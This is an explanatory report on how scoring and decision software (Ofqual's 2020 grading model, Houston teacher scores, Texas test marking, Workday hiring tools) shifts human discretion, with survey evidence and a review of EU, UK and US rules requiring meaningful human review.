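If a chemistry class of 20 has earlier results much like those of previous classes, then q equals p, and the class receives the school's past grades.

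| Grade | School's past share | Places in this year's class | Teacher's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| A | 10% | 2 | 3 |
| B | 25% | 5 | 6 |
| C | 40% | 8 | 7 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| U (fail) | 5% | 1 | 0 |

The teacher expects the best pupil to get an A*, but she gets an A because nobody at the school has had an A* in the past three years. She could not have avoided this by being even better, since she was already ranked first. The pupil ranked last fails because one in 20 failed in the past, although the teacher expected the whole class to pass. Nine of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teacher gave them. A slightly stronger class might not have helped the best pupil either. If its earlier results raised the expected share of A*s by two percentage points, that would amount to 0.4 of a pupil. (The national boundaries could still move someone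 close to the next grade.)

Past results are a poor guide to how a very small class will do. In a class of four, each pupil is a quarter of the total, so one unusual year can greatly change the school's record. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades unchanged where a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, and gave them some weight where it had up to about 15. Since teachers had generally been generous, this favoured pupils in small classes, which are more common in private schools.

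The A-level results came out on 13 August. About 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. Many of these reductions may have been right, because the teachers' grades were too high overall to match earlier years. But nobody could tell which ones, because the pupils had not sat exams. The model could predict a school's overall results fairly well and still be badly wrong about its best pupil.

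Pupils had little chance of correcting a mistake themselves. Under the original rules, an appeal against a calculated grade had to come from the school, which could object, for example, that an exam board had used the wrong data. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Ofqual's *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) dates the decision to award the teachers' grades to 17 August. Pupils whose calculated grade was higher could keep it, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The return to teachers' grades undid every reduction the model had made, including any that had corrected an over-generous grade.

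In a normal year, the exam boards' markers decide A-level grades. Teachers gained case-level discretion over them only because of the pandemic. The model removed most of that discretion, and the withdrawal of the model left teachers with far more than they had in 2019. Even under the model, teachers' rankings determined which pupils got their school's few top grades. Ofqual held the rule-level discretion, including the decision about which classes were too small for the model.

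### Houston's teacher scores

Ofqual published its method, so outsiders could work out why a pupil had lost a grade. Teachers in Houston had no such explanation when their school district used value-added scores in their appraisals between 2011 and 2015. A low score could lower a teacher's rating, which could lead to dismissal. The scores also affected bonuses, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports. A private company calculated the scores with its own secret formula. According to Education Week (2017), neither the teachers nor the district could see how the company calculated them or verify the results.

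In a hypothetical case, the company scores a teacher on 25 pupils, who average three points below their predicted scores. Five of them spent the year in another class and were included by mistake. Those five averaged 15 points below prediction, which accounts for the entire shortfall (5 × 15 = 25 × 3), so the 20 pupils she did teach matched their predictions on average. She can prove this only if she sees the list of pupils with their predicted and actual scores. To check whether the predictions were reasonable, she would need the formula as well. Correcting her score might also change her colleagues' scores, because this kind of model estimates them together.

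Seven teachers and their union sued the district in 2014. In the *Amended Summary Judgment* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith wrote that an employer's impulse to quantify performance is "neither new nor inherently objectionable". The company understandably wanted to keep its formula secret, but the US Constitution requires public employers to follow a fair procedure before they take someone's job away.

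Courthouse News reports that Smith relied on a 1982 decision about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. Smith agreed with the teachers that they, too, were entitled to test the accuracy of their results themselves.

The judge rejected the union's other constitutional arguments. According to the AI Incident Database, he found that the union could not prove that the system was too vague, or that it had no rational link to the district's aim of having an effective teacher in every classroom. His ruling let the claim about fair procedure go ahead but did not establish that any particular score was wrong. Amrein-Beardsley, an education researcher, still considers the ruling a significant departure, because earlier federal rulings had upheld the use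 of such scores to dismiss teachers.

The two sides settled in October 2017, before a trial. The district agreed not to dismiss a teacher because of value-added scores "as long as the teacher is unable to independently test or challenge the score", in the words of the union's press release (reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, Ravitch, 2017). The district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, said the settlement ended the practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. In principle, the district could use the scores again if it found a company that would open its formula to inspection.

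The scores had reduced the influence of principals, who could watch a teacher at work but could not correct a doubtful score. The company chose the statistical model, and the district decided how much the scores would count. The district therefore had formal authority over dismissals but could not check one of the main reasons for them. Principals' opinions carried more weight once the scores were no longer used, though Lipsky had found that principals rarely visited classrooms.

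Because the constitutional rule applies to public employers, it would not help someone whom a private company's software had turned down for a job.

### Texas's automated scoring

Texas uses software to mark pupils' written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR, but sends some to people. The state had redesigned the tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. The state education agency collected 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds, and the software learned from them to give the marks a person would have given.

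The software scores each answer first, and at least 25 per cent then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. Some go because the software has low confidence in its score. Others are unusual, for instance because they repeat the question, use words the software does not recognise or seem to be off topic. If a person scores an answer, that score becomes the official one, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for Texas schools. Other human scores are used to monitor the software during marking.

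The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the software did not score low-confidence answers well. The agency sees this as a sign that the answers that need human scoring are being sent to people. That is reasonable, but the software could still score high-confidence answers wrongly. The agency also checked a random sample, which would include such answers, and found that the scoring of every question met its criteria. This is reassuring evidence that the software closely matches human scorers, but weaker evidence that it recognises a good argument rather than merely rewarding sophisticated vocabulary.

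Computers now score roughly three quarters of written answers on STAAR tests, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Some district leaders were still not convinced by the software. Dallas asked the state to rescore thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up.

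The tests that a district sends in are probably the strongest cases, like the denials that patients appeal, so the software didn't necessarily get a third of all tests wrong. Two people can also give the same essay different marks. To find out whether the software was at fault, the state could ask human scorers to re-mark a random mixture of answers already marked by software and by people, without telling them which were which. If the software's scores changed more often than the human ones, or mostly in one direction, the software would be the likely cause.

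Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored longer answers in reading tests when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level, according to a Texas Education Agency notice. This helps pupils whose families or schools would not have asked for a rescore, but it also makes results slightly more generous. Suppose 1,000 pupils are one point below a level and another 1,000 have just reached it, and a second scorer would raise one pupil in ten by a point and lower one in ten by a point. Rescoring only the first group would move 100 pupils up a level, while rescoring both groups would also move 100 down.

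In September 2026, nine schools and five districts received higher state ratings after another round of rescoring. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that the answers consisted of a number, a word or a short phrase, and that the agency said its automated scoring engine had marked none of them. The case shows that small scoring errors can change ratings, whatever their source.

The people who lost case-level discretion in Texas were temporary scorers, who already had to follow a marking guide. Pupils' own teachers never marked these tests. The agency gained rule-level discretion, because whoever sets the confidence threshold for sending an answer to a person decides how many pupils' answers a person will read. Pupils have a better chance of getting a mistake corrected than Houston's teachers had, because parents and educators can ask for a rescore. ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI* says that human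 scorers then review the answer.

### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants seldom know when software has scored them, let alone how to ask for another review. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools, sometimes within hours of applying, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Such quick rejections suggest that nobody studied those applications for long, but they don't show whether a Workday score, a filter chosen by the employer or a hurried recruiter was responsible.

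The case concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills on a CV with those in a job advertisement; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits the job; and Fetch, which searches for earlier applicants to suggest for new vacancies. Mobley and the other plaintiffs argue that these tools learned from past hiring and put applicants at a disadvantage because of race, sex, age or disability. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others. They would not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

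A Workday spokesperson responded in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the tools assess only job qualifications. Like UnitedHealth, Workday points to the people who formally have discretion, while the plaintiffs dispute how much those people have in practice.

The effect of a biased score on hiring depends on how closely recruiters follow it. If recruiters respond to scores in the same way for every applicant and treat applicants alike in other respects,

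gap in interview rates = algorithmic sensitivity × gap in the share with a high score

Suppose the software gives a high score to 60 per cent of younger applicants and 40 per cent of equally qualified older ones. If algorithmic sensitivity is 0.5, the older applicants' interview rate will be ten percentage points lower. If recruiters react to scores as little as the admissions officers Lee and colleagues studied (a sensitivity of 0.004), the difference will be less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same biased software could therefore do serious harm at one employer and almost none at another.

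In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to sue together over age despite this variation, so that others over 40 could learn of the case and join it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged people over 40, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. She also said that a low score might count as a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes her description of the applicants' common injury as being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". If that is the injury, an unequal score matters even when a recruiter would have rejected the applicant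 anyway.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the other claims as class actions too. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the existing age group. She has not ruled on either request, and the hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

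Workday argues that no evidence shows that its tools scored most of the people who joined the case. It says that each customer decides whether to turn the features on and how to set them up, and that most customers never used Candidate Skills Match. It also says that the data it handed over do not contain applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday's filing compares 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not. Applicants in the case reported the same outcomes from both groups, either rejection or no reply.

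That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence with or without scoring software, and people who join a lawsuit like this have mostly been unsuccessful. A useful comparison would use the ages and scores of everyone who applied to test whether older applicants did relatively worse at the employers that used the tools. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because nobody can calculate that difference without knowing how old the applicants were.

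The age claim also depends on an unsettled point of law. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have held the same. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

If the plaintiffs are right, recruiters lost effective discretion over applicants with low scores, while Workday and the employers that turned the tools on gained rule-level discretion. If Workday is right, recruiters kept most of their discretion. Either way, an applicant had little chance of correcting a mistake. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, told the court that she received rejections that wrongly said she did not meet a job's minimum requirement. Boursorama cites experts who think there have been few such lawsuits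 partly because many applicants do not know that employers use AI software.

### What the UK regulator found

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked employers how they used recruitment software and published the results in 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*. The exercise was voluntary and not an audit, so employers could choose what to show. According to the report's *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers, talking to 16 by video and corresponding with the other 21. After looking at privacy notices, risk assessments and some demonstrations, it concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably using software alone to make decisions about candidates.

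That is 43 per cent. The share among all British employers may be different, because the ICO picked employers that seemed likely to use these tools, partly from case studies on the software companies' websites. It also chose them to cover different industries, products and stages of recruitment.

In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. Under UK law, whether software only supports a decision depends on whether a person can exert real influence over the decision before it takes effect. The ICO disagreed with the employers because it often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

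One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but she concentrates on the green ones, reads some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as automated, although the manager clicked the button. Every candidate's file reaches a person, so the routing share is 100 per cent, but in effect the colours determine which candidates she considers.

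The number of applications makes this hard to avoid. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending two minutes on each would take one person about 333 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. Employers buy the software largely to save that time, and they cannot save all of it if someone still weighs every application.

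Some employers begin with "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically filter out anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not treat the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. Checking the right to work may require no judgement, but employers ask about required skills and qualifications in the same way, and an applicant with an equivalent foreign qualification may find that neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate.

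In practice, hiring managers thus lost discretion over low-scoring candidates, partly because of how they chose to spend their time. Employers gained discretion over the scoring rules, since recruiters set how much qualities such as adaptability count towards a score. The ICO says this work does not count as human involvement in a decision, because it happens long before anyone applies and cannot change the result for a particular applicant.

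Few candidates had a realistic way to correct an error. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that only two employers offered human review of recruitment decisions, and they treated it as a general complaints procedure. In another case study, an employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and decide who would meet a recruiter. The employer's emails told candidates they could ask for a person to intervene, but it had no process for handling such requests.

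Employers almost always said that rejected candidates rarely questioned a decision, and the ICO could not tell why. The candidates may have been satisfied, or they may have received a standard rejection email that did not mention a score. All 16 employers have agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations, and the ICO has asked them for evidence that they are doing so.

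## Surveys and fieldwork among the people who decide

Employers told the ICO that their software only supported hiring managers, who still chose the candidates. Researchers can ask workers about this in surveys or watch them decide during fieldwork. Both methods can detect judgement that a decision log doesn't record, but neither can easily show how often that judgement changed the outcome.

### A decline that began before AI

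Researchers on the UK Skills and Employment Survey have interviewed national samples of workers eight times since 1986. They ask employees how much personal influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. *What is Happening to Participation at Work* (Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer from 4 ("a great deal") to 1 ("not much at all"), averages the four scores and rounds the result. It counts employees with a rounded score of 4 as having high discretion.

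By this measure, 44 per cent of employees had high discretion in 2012 and 34 per cent in 2024. The share was 62 per cent in 1992, according to an article for IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement. The 2012 and 2024 surveys each covered roughly 3,000 people, so the ten-point fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. Only 32 per cent of the people selected in 2024 gave an interview, but this would distort the trend only if the kind of people who refuse had changed since 2012.

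Rounding can make a small change look large. An employee who answers "a great deal" twice and "a fair amount" twice averages 3.5, which rounds up to 4. If one more answer changes to "a fair amount", her average is 3.25, which rounds down to 3, and she drops out of the high group, although she still reports at least a fair amount of influence in all four answers. So the fall does not mean that one employee in ten lost control of their work.

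The questions also concern people's control over their own work, which can differ from their discretion over a case. A recruiter who chooses her pace, tasks and methods could truthfully report high discretion even if software rejected most applicants before she saw them. A claims reviewer with a strict hourly quota might report low discretion even if she decided each claim freely.

The timing rules out AI as the main cause of the long decline. The share of workers with high discretion fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, stayed at a similar level until 2012, and then fell again. Of the 28 percentage points lost since 1992, 18 were lost by 2012, ten years before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the rest were lost between 2012 and 2017. AI may have contributed after that, but the same years included Brexit and the pandemic, and Gallie and colleagues do not test whether any of these caused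 the fall. Older software and performance targets could have reduced discretion in any period.

After 2017, the fall was especially steep in caring, sales and associate professional jobs. Gallie and colleagues group occupations too broadly to show what happened to recruiters, doctors or teachers. Another report from the same survey, *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption*, describes AI use in late 2023 and the first half of 2024. Comparing users with non-users in that period could mislead. If AI spread first among professionals, who already have more discretion than most workers, users might report more discretion than non-users even where AI had reduced it. A better test would compare the same occupations before and after they adopted AI.

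The survey's interviewers also ask employees how much say they have in decisions that affect how they do their jobs, which is close to asking about discretion over the rules. In 2024, 74 per cent said managers held meetings where staff could express their views, but only 28 per cent thought they could influence the decisions. Between 2017 and 2024, this influence fell most among higher-skilled employees, including managers and professionals. If discretion moved from individual cases to the rules, most of these employees did not gain it.

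### Managers who report more autonomy

OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Researchers asked whether their firms provided any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of firms used at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

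These figures cover much more than AI, because a firm counts as a user if it has software that allocates shifts or records working hours. Tools that evaluate workers are closer to the decisions at issue here. About 90 per cent of American firms had them, compared with 35 per cent of European firms and 11 per cent of Japanese ones.

Among managers who used such tools, 60 per cent said the tools improved their decisions. The OECD attributes this to better information, greater speed and more autonomy, though it does not give the share who reported more autonomy. Nobody checked whether the decisions had improved, and the managers' own opinion is weak evidence, since those who overruled job tests in the study by Hoffman and colleagues presumably also thought they were choosing well.

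People can gain autonomy without gaining effective discretion. In the OECD survey, 27 per cent of users reported trouble following the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A manager may feel freer because she no longer needs a colleague's approval, yet have little basis for rejecting what the software proposes.

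The British and OECD results can both be right, since they come from different countries and mostly from different kinds of workers. Suppose an insurer installs software that times its claims reviewers. Their manager can now see who is slow without asking anyone and decide alone whom to warn, while the reviewers lose some control over how long they spend on a file. The same software would appear to increase autonomy in a survey of managers and reduce it in a survey of reviewers.

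Workers seem to have limited influence over whether and how employers use these tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, notes that 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers but that these firms mainly consulted managers. The unions have an interest in stressing this. But in a Finnish survey summarised by the think tank FEPS, fewer than half of workers were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence decisions about algorithms.

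### Discretion in less visible places

For *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Supporters of predictive software in both places described it as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Many of the staff resented it, fearing that it would devalue their experience and help managers monitor them. Some were slow to use it, and some obscured the data.

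Brayne and Christin conclude that the software moved discretion to less visible, and therefore less accountable, parts of the organisation. In a hypothetical court, for example, a risk tool adds two points if a defendant has previously missed a hearing. One defendant once arrived an hour late because his bus broke down, and the officer who fills in the form has to decide whether that counts as a missed hearing. If she ticks the box, his score rises enough for the tool to recommend detention. Nobody asks the officer why she ticked it, though the judge must explain her own decision in open court.

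*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reports a case of this kind of discretion in US child welfare, where caseworkers changed the scores they entered into an algorithm called CANS to increase foster-care payments. The algorithm had left them less room for judgement about the child, so they used their discretion when filling in the form. Some may have been correcting payments they thought unfair, but the changed scores hid a decision about money inside an assessment of need.

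A choice about what to enter into a risk tool can affect several later decisions. Undark's *A Calculating Look at Criminal Justice* (2018) quotes Christin as saying that risk tools are used at every step of the criminal justice system and "build on top of each other". *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing* finds that police officers' discretion still matters in producing crime predictions and in acting on them.

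Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the software than the court's legal professionals, who could ignore it without consequences. Brayne and Christin relate this to the police department's hierarchy and closer managerial oversight. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), qualitative studies have consistently found that court staff have mixed opinions of risk scores and that some use them in hearings more than others.

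When a judge says nothing about a score, a researcher watching her cannot tell whether the score influenced her. Recommendations did influence bail judges in Kentucky, though the courts and tools there were different.

### Where the work was already standardised

Putri and Syahrina compare 21 case studies, published between 2020 and 2025, of automated decisions in public agencies. They classify discretion as curtailed if officials became less able to override the system, enabled if the system helped them decide, and continued if they kept their own judgement by adjusting, ignoring or working around the system.

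| Field | Studies | Usual role of the software | Effect on officials' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | Recommends | Curtailed |
| Employment services | 4 | Decides unless a person intervenes | Curtailed most strongly |
| Permits, licences and inspections | 2 | Recommends | Enabled, with some curtailment |
| Policing and security | 1 | Provides information | Continued |
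| Courts | 1 | Recommends | Enabled, with some curtailment |

They argue that automation's effect on discretion depends on how far the work could already follow standard rules. Employment offices sort jobseekers into categories, such as those at risk of long-term unemployment, and software can do much of this. Swedish officials still formally made the final decision but faced strong restrictions on departing from the software's recommendation, and they described themselves as "operators of the system". In Estonia, the law on unemployment insurance left officials nothing to interpret, so automation removed little discretion.

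In a Polish case study, employment caseworkers overrode the system in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, possibly because they usually agreed with it. They also had less control than before. Policymakers had designed the scoring and included factors that were not in the legislation, such as a jobseeker's willingness to commute long distances. Caseworkers kept some discretion over how they entered and interpreted jobseekers' answers.

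Social assistance was harder to standardise. Officials still dealt with missing data, conflicting records, unusual circumstances and appeals. Practitioners in Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality, estimated that the automation "makes about one third of the decision".

Portugal is an exception to the pattern. Its employment counsellors did the same kind of work as those in Sweden and Poland, but they kept considerable discretion because the system was immature, poorly integrated into their work and based on data from 2009 and 2010. Some counsellors accepted its results only to justify a decision or to comply with a requirement. Standardised work is easier to automate, but staff may still have reason to disregard a bad system.

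The comparison between fields is weak where it rests on a single study, as it does for policing. That study covered Dutch national security officials, who treated the software as optional advice. But the police officers Brayne and Christin studied had less freedom to ignore their software than the court staff did. Closeness of supervision may therefore matter as much as the type of work. The review also covers only open-access articles in English, and ten of the 21 studies come from Sweden or the Netherlands.

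Some of the classifications are debatable too. In the court study, paralegals used software to prepare cases before hearings. They correctly identified the judge's decision 67 per cent of the time without it and 48 per cent with it. Putri and Syahrina classify the software as mainly enabling because people checked its output and judges kept the final say. These safeguards may have protected the people in the cases, but the software doesn't seem to have improved the paralegals' judgement.

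Readers can also easily confuse how much discretion people have left with how much they lost. Suppose employment staff settled 30 per cent of cases by their own judgement before automation and 5 per cent afterwards, while social workers went from 90 to 60 per cent. The social workers lost more discretion, 30 percentage points compared with 25, even though they still have much more of it than the employment staff.

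The review has no category for hiring, hospitals or schools. By its reasoning, first-round screening of job applications and routine insurance claims should resemble the sorting of jobseekers, while teaching should resemble social work. Evidence from those fields partly fits this reasoning. The ICO often found that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants, whereas advisers at Georgia State used much information that was not in their students' records.

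### When workers and records disagree

Workarounds can make a decision log misleading. Suppose a caseworker disagrees with the software in 20 out of 100 cases. In five, she overrides it openly. In the other 15, she changes an answer on the form until the software recommends what she wants, then accepts the recommendation. The log shows an override rate of 5 per cent, but her judgement changed the result in 20 per cent of cases. A log of every version of the form would show the changes, but not whether she was correcting mistakes or inventing answers. To find that out, a fieldworker could watch her work and ask why she made the changes.

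Interviews can also help researchers tell whether staff follow a system's recommendation because they agree with it or because they fear blame. These cases look the same in a log. Staff may explain their reasons to a researcher who promises not to tell their employer.

But people do not always know what influences them. The radiologists who counted the same evidence twice had no reason to notice it. Others may hide a workaround that breaks the rules, or overstate their independence. The Dutch security officials strongly resisted the idea of becoming "rubber stampers", but people who take pride in their judgement would probably do so whether or not they usually followed the software.

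Small field sites are also a poor guide to how common a practice is. If a researcher sees three of ten caseworkers randomly sampled from a large workforce alter their forms, the true share could be from about 7 to 65 per cent. Caseworkers who agree to be watched are unlikely to be a random sample, and they may behave more carefully than usual.

Fieldwork can tell researchers what to look for in a larger set of records. Suppose they learn that caseworkers raise children's scores to reach the ten points that bring a higher foster payment. From the general pattern of scores, they would expect about 100 children to score nine and 100 to score ten. If the records show 60 and 140, staff probably raised about 40 children's scores from nine to ten. Researchers could not tell from the records which children these were or whether their original scores were too low, so they would still have to talk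 to the caseworkers and look at the children's files.

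## Laws and designs meant to keep human judgement

Some caseworkers keep their judgement without permission, by changing a form until the software gives the result they think is right. Lawmakers have tried to protect judgement openly, mostly by requiring a person to take part in certain decisions. An employer or insurer can obey such a rule and still leave that person little chance of affecting the result, so the rule's effect depends largely on what it requires the person to do.

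### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

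An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score without checking it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines in which European regulators said that human involvement must be more than a "token review".

It is less obvious what happens when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerns a woman whom a lender turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weight of each factor secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the customer "draws strongly" on it. If it were not, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because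 it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. That finding doesn't fully show that banks deferred to the score, since they might have refused many of the same people on other grounds. The Court also set no figure for how strongly a bank or other customer must rely on a score. By the same reasoning, a company that scores job applicants could fall under Article 22 if employers follow its scores closely. A score that hardly affects the decisions of the people who see it, like the one in Lee and colleagues' admissions trial, probably would not.

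In 2025 the Court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company that wants to keep its formula secret must make that claim to a regulator or court, and cannot simply refuse to answer.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's software blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without any human intervention. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber plans to appeal, denies ever automating permanent deactivations, and says that only 126 European drivers lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The case leaves open how the regulator would have treated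 suspensions that an employee confirmed after only glancing at each driver's record.

### The British test

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

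The Act counts a decision as solely automated if nobody had any meaningful involvement in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) proposes that a meaningfully involved person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
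- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Entering data for the system to process does not count as meaningful involvement either. A caseworker who slightly alters the answers on a form can determine the outcome, but in law she would have played no meaningful part in the decision.

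The regulator's example of sufficient involvement is a manager who reviews the attendance data before warning an employee whom the clocking-in system has flagged for lateness. The draft asks organisations to record how a person was involved, but a record that the manager opened the data would not show whether it could have changed her decision. Knowing how often such managers decide against a warning would help to judge this.

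The guidance still seems to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the ICO planned a final version for the summer. The ICO said on its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would withdraw the older guidance only once the new text was final. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, was still to come in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), and is not expected to take effect before 2027.

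The change in the law alters what an organisation gains by adding a token reviewer. In the EU, if the review counted as meaningful, a ban on automating the decision would not apply. In the UK, the employer could usually automate the decision anyway, so adding a reviewer would mainly free it from having to offer applicants the safeguards. An applicant could then be worse off with a careless reviewer than with none, because she would lose the right to demand a proper review.

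Under Dutch guidance, assessors should consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The ICO's five criteria do not clearly require this. Considering those factors would give the person's private information a place in the decision.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

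The EU AI Act regulates systems that only advise people as well as those that decide alone. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, admission to schools and universities, the marking of students' work, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard it or stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

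These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed. For AI in products that already need safety approval, which include many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) already draws on the article to explain the purpose of human involvement.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but no one has to show that they do so when they should. A developer might add an override button and a warning about automation bias, and an employer might run a training course. The Pakistani trial of diagnostic advice suggests that training alone is weak protection.

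### American rules on denials and dismissals

US lawmakers have mostly regulated particular decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, and Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, require a clinician's judgement before a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Federal rules already required something similar of Medicare Advantage insurers. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", concerns employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

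| Rule | Decisions covered | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Be competent in the clinical issue, and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Denying care as medically unnecessary | Review each case individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source |
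| Federal Medicare Advantage rules | Denying care as medically unnecessary | Have expertise in the relevant field of medicine, and consider the individual patient |
| California SB 947 | Firing or disciplining an employee, where the employer relies primarily on software | Corroborate the output, and reject it if it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading |

California's insurance rule deals mainly with the information behind a decision. An insurer may not base a denial solely on group data, so a forecast based on similar patients would not be enough. Arizona's rule deals more with the independence of the judgement, and it applies to a nurse's recommendation as well as a computer's. But a medical director who reads the file and then agrees with the software every time could satisfy either rule.

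None of the three insurance rules sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum caseload. A director with 60 denials to consider in an eight-hour day would have eight minutes for each, without a break. The rules also don't cover the staff who choose which cases a director sees. According to naviHealth, physicians already made the denials that insurers often reversed on appeal. State laws would not have helped naviHealth's patients, because federal law generally overrides them for Medicare Advantage.

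In 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that a predicted length of stay could not by itself justify ending care in a nursing facility. This guidance addresses the naviHealth dispute more directly than either state law does, but it still lets an insurer use the prediction to decide when to review a patient's stay.

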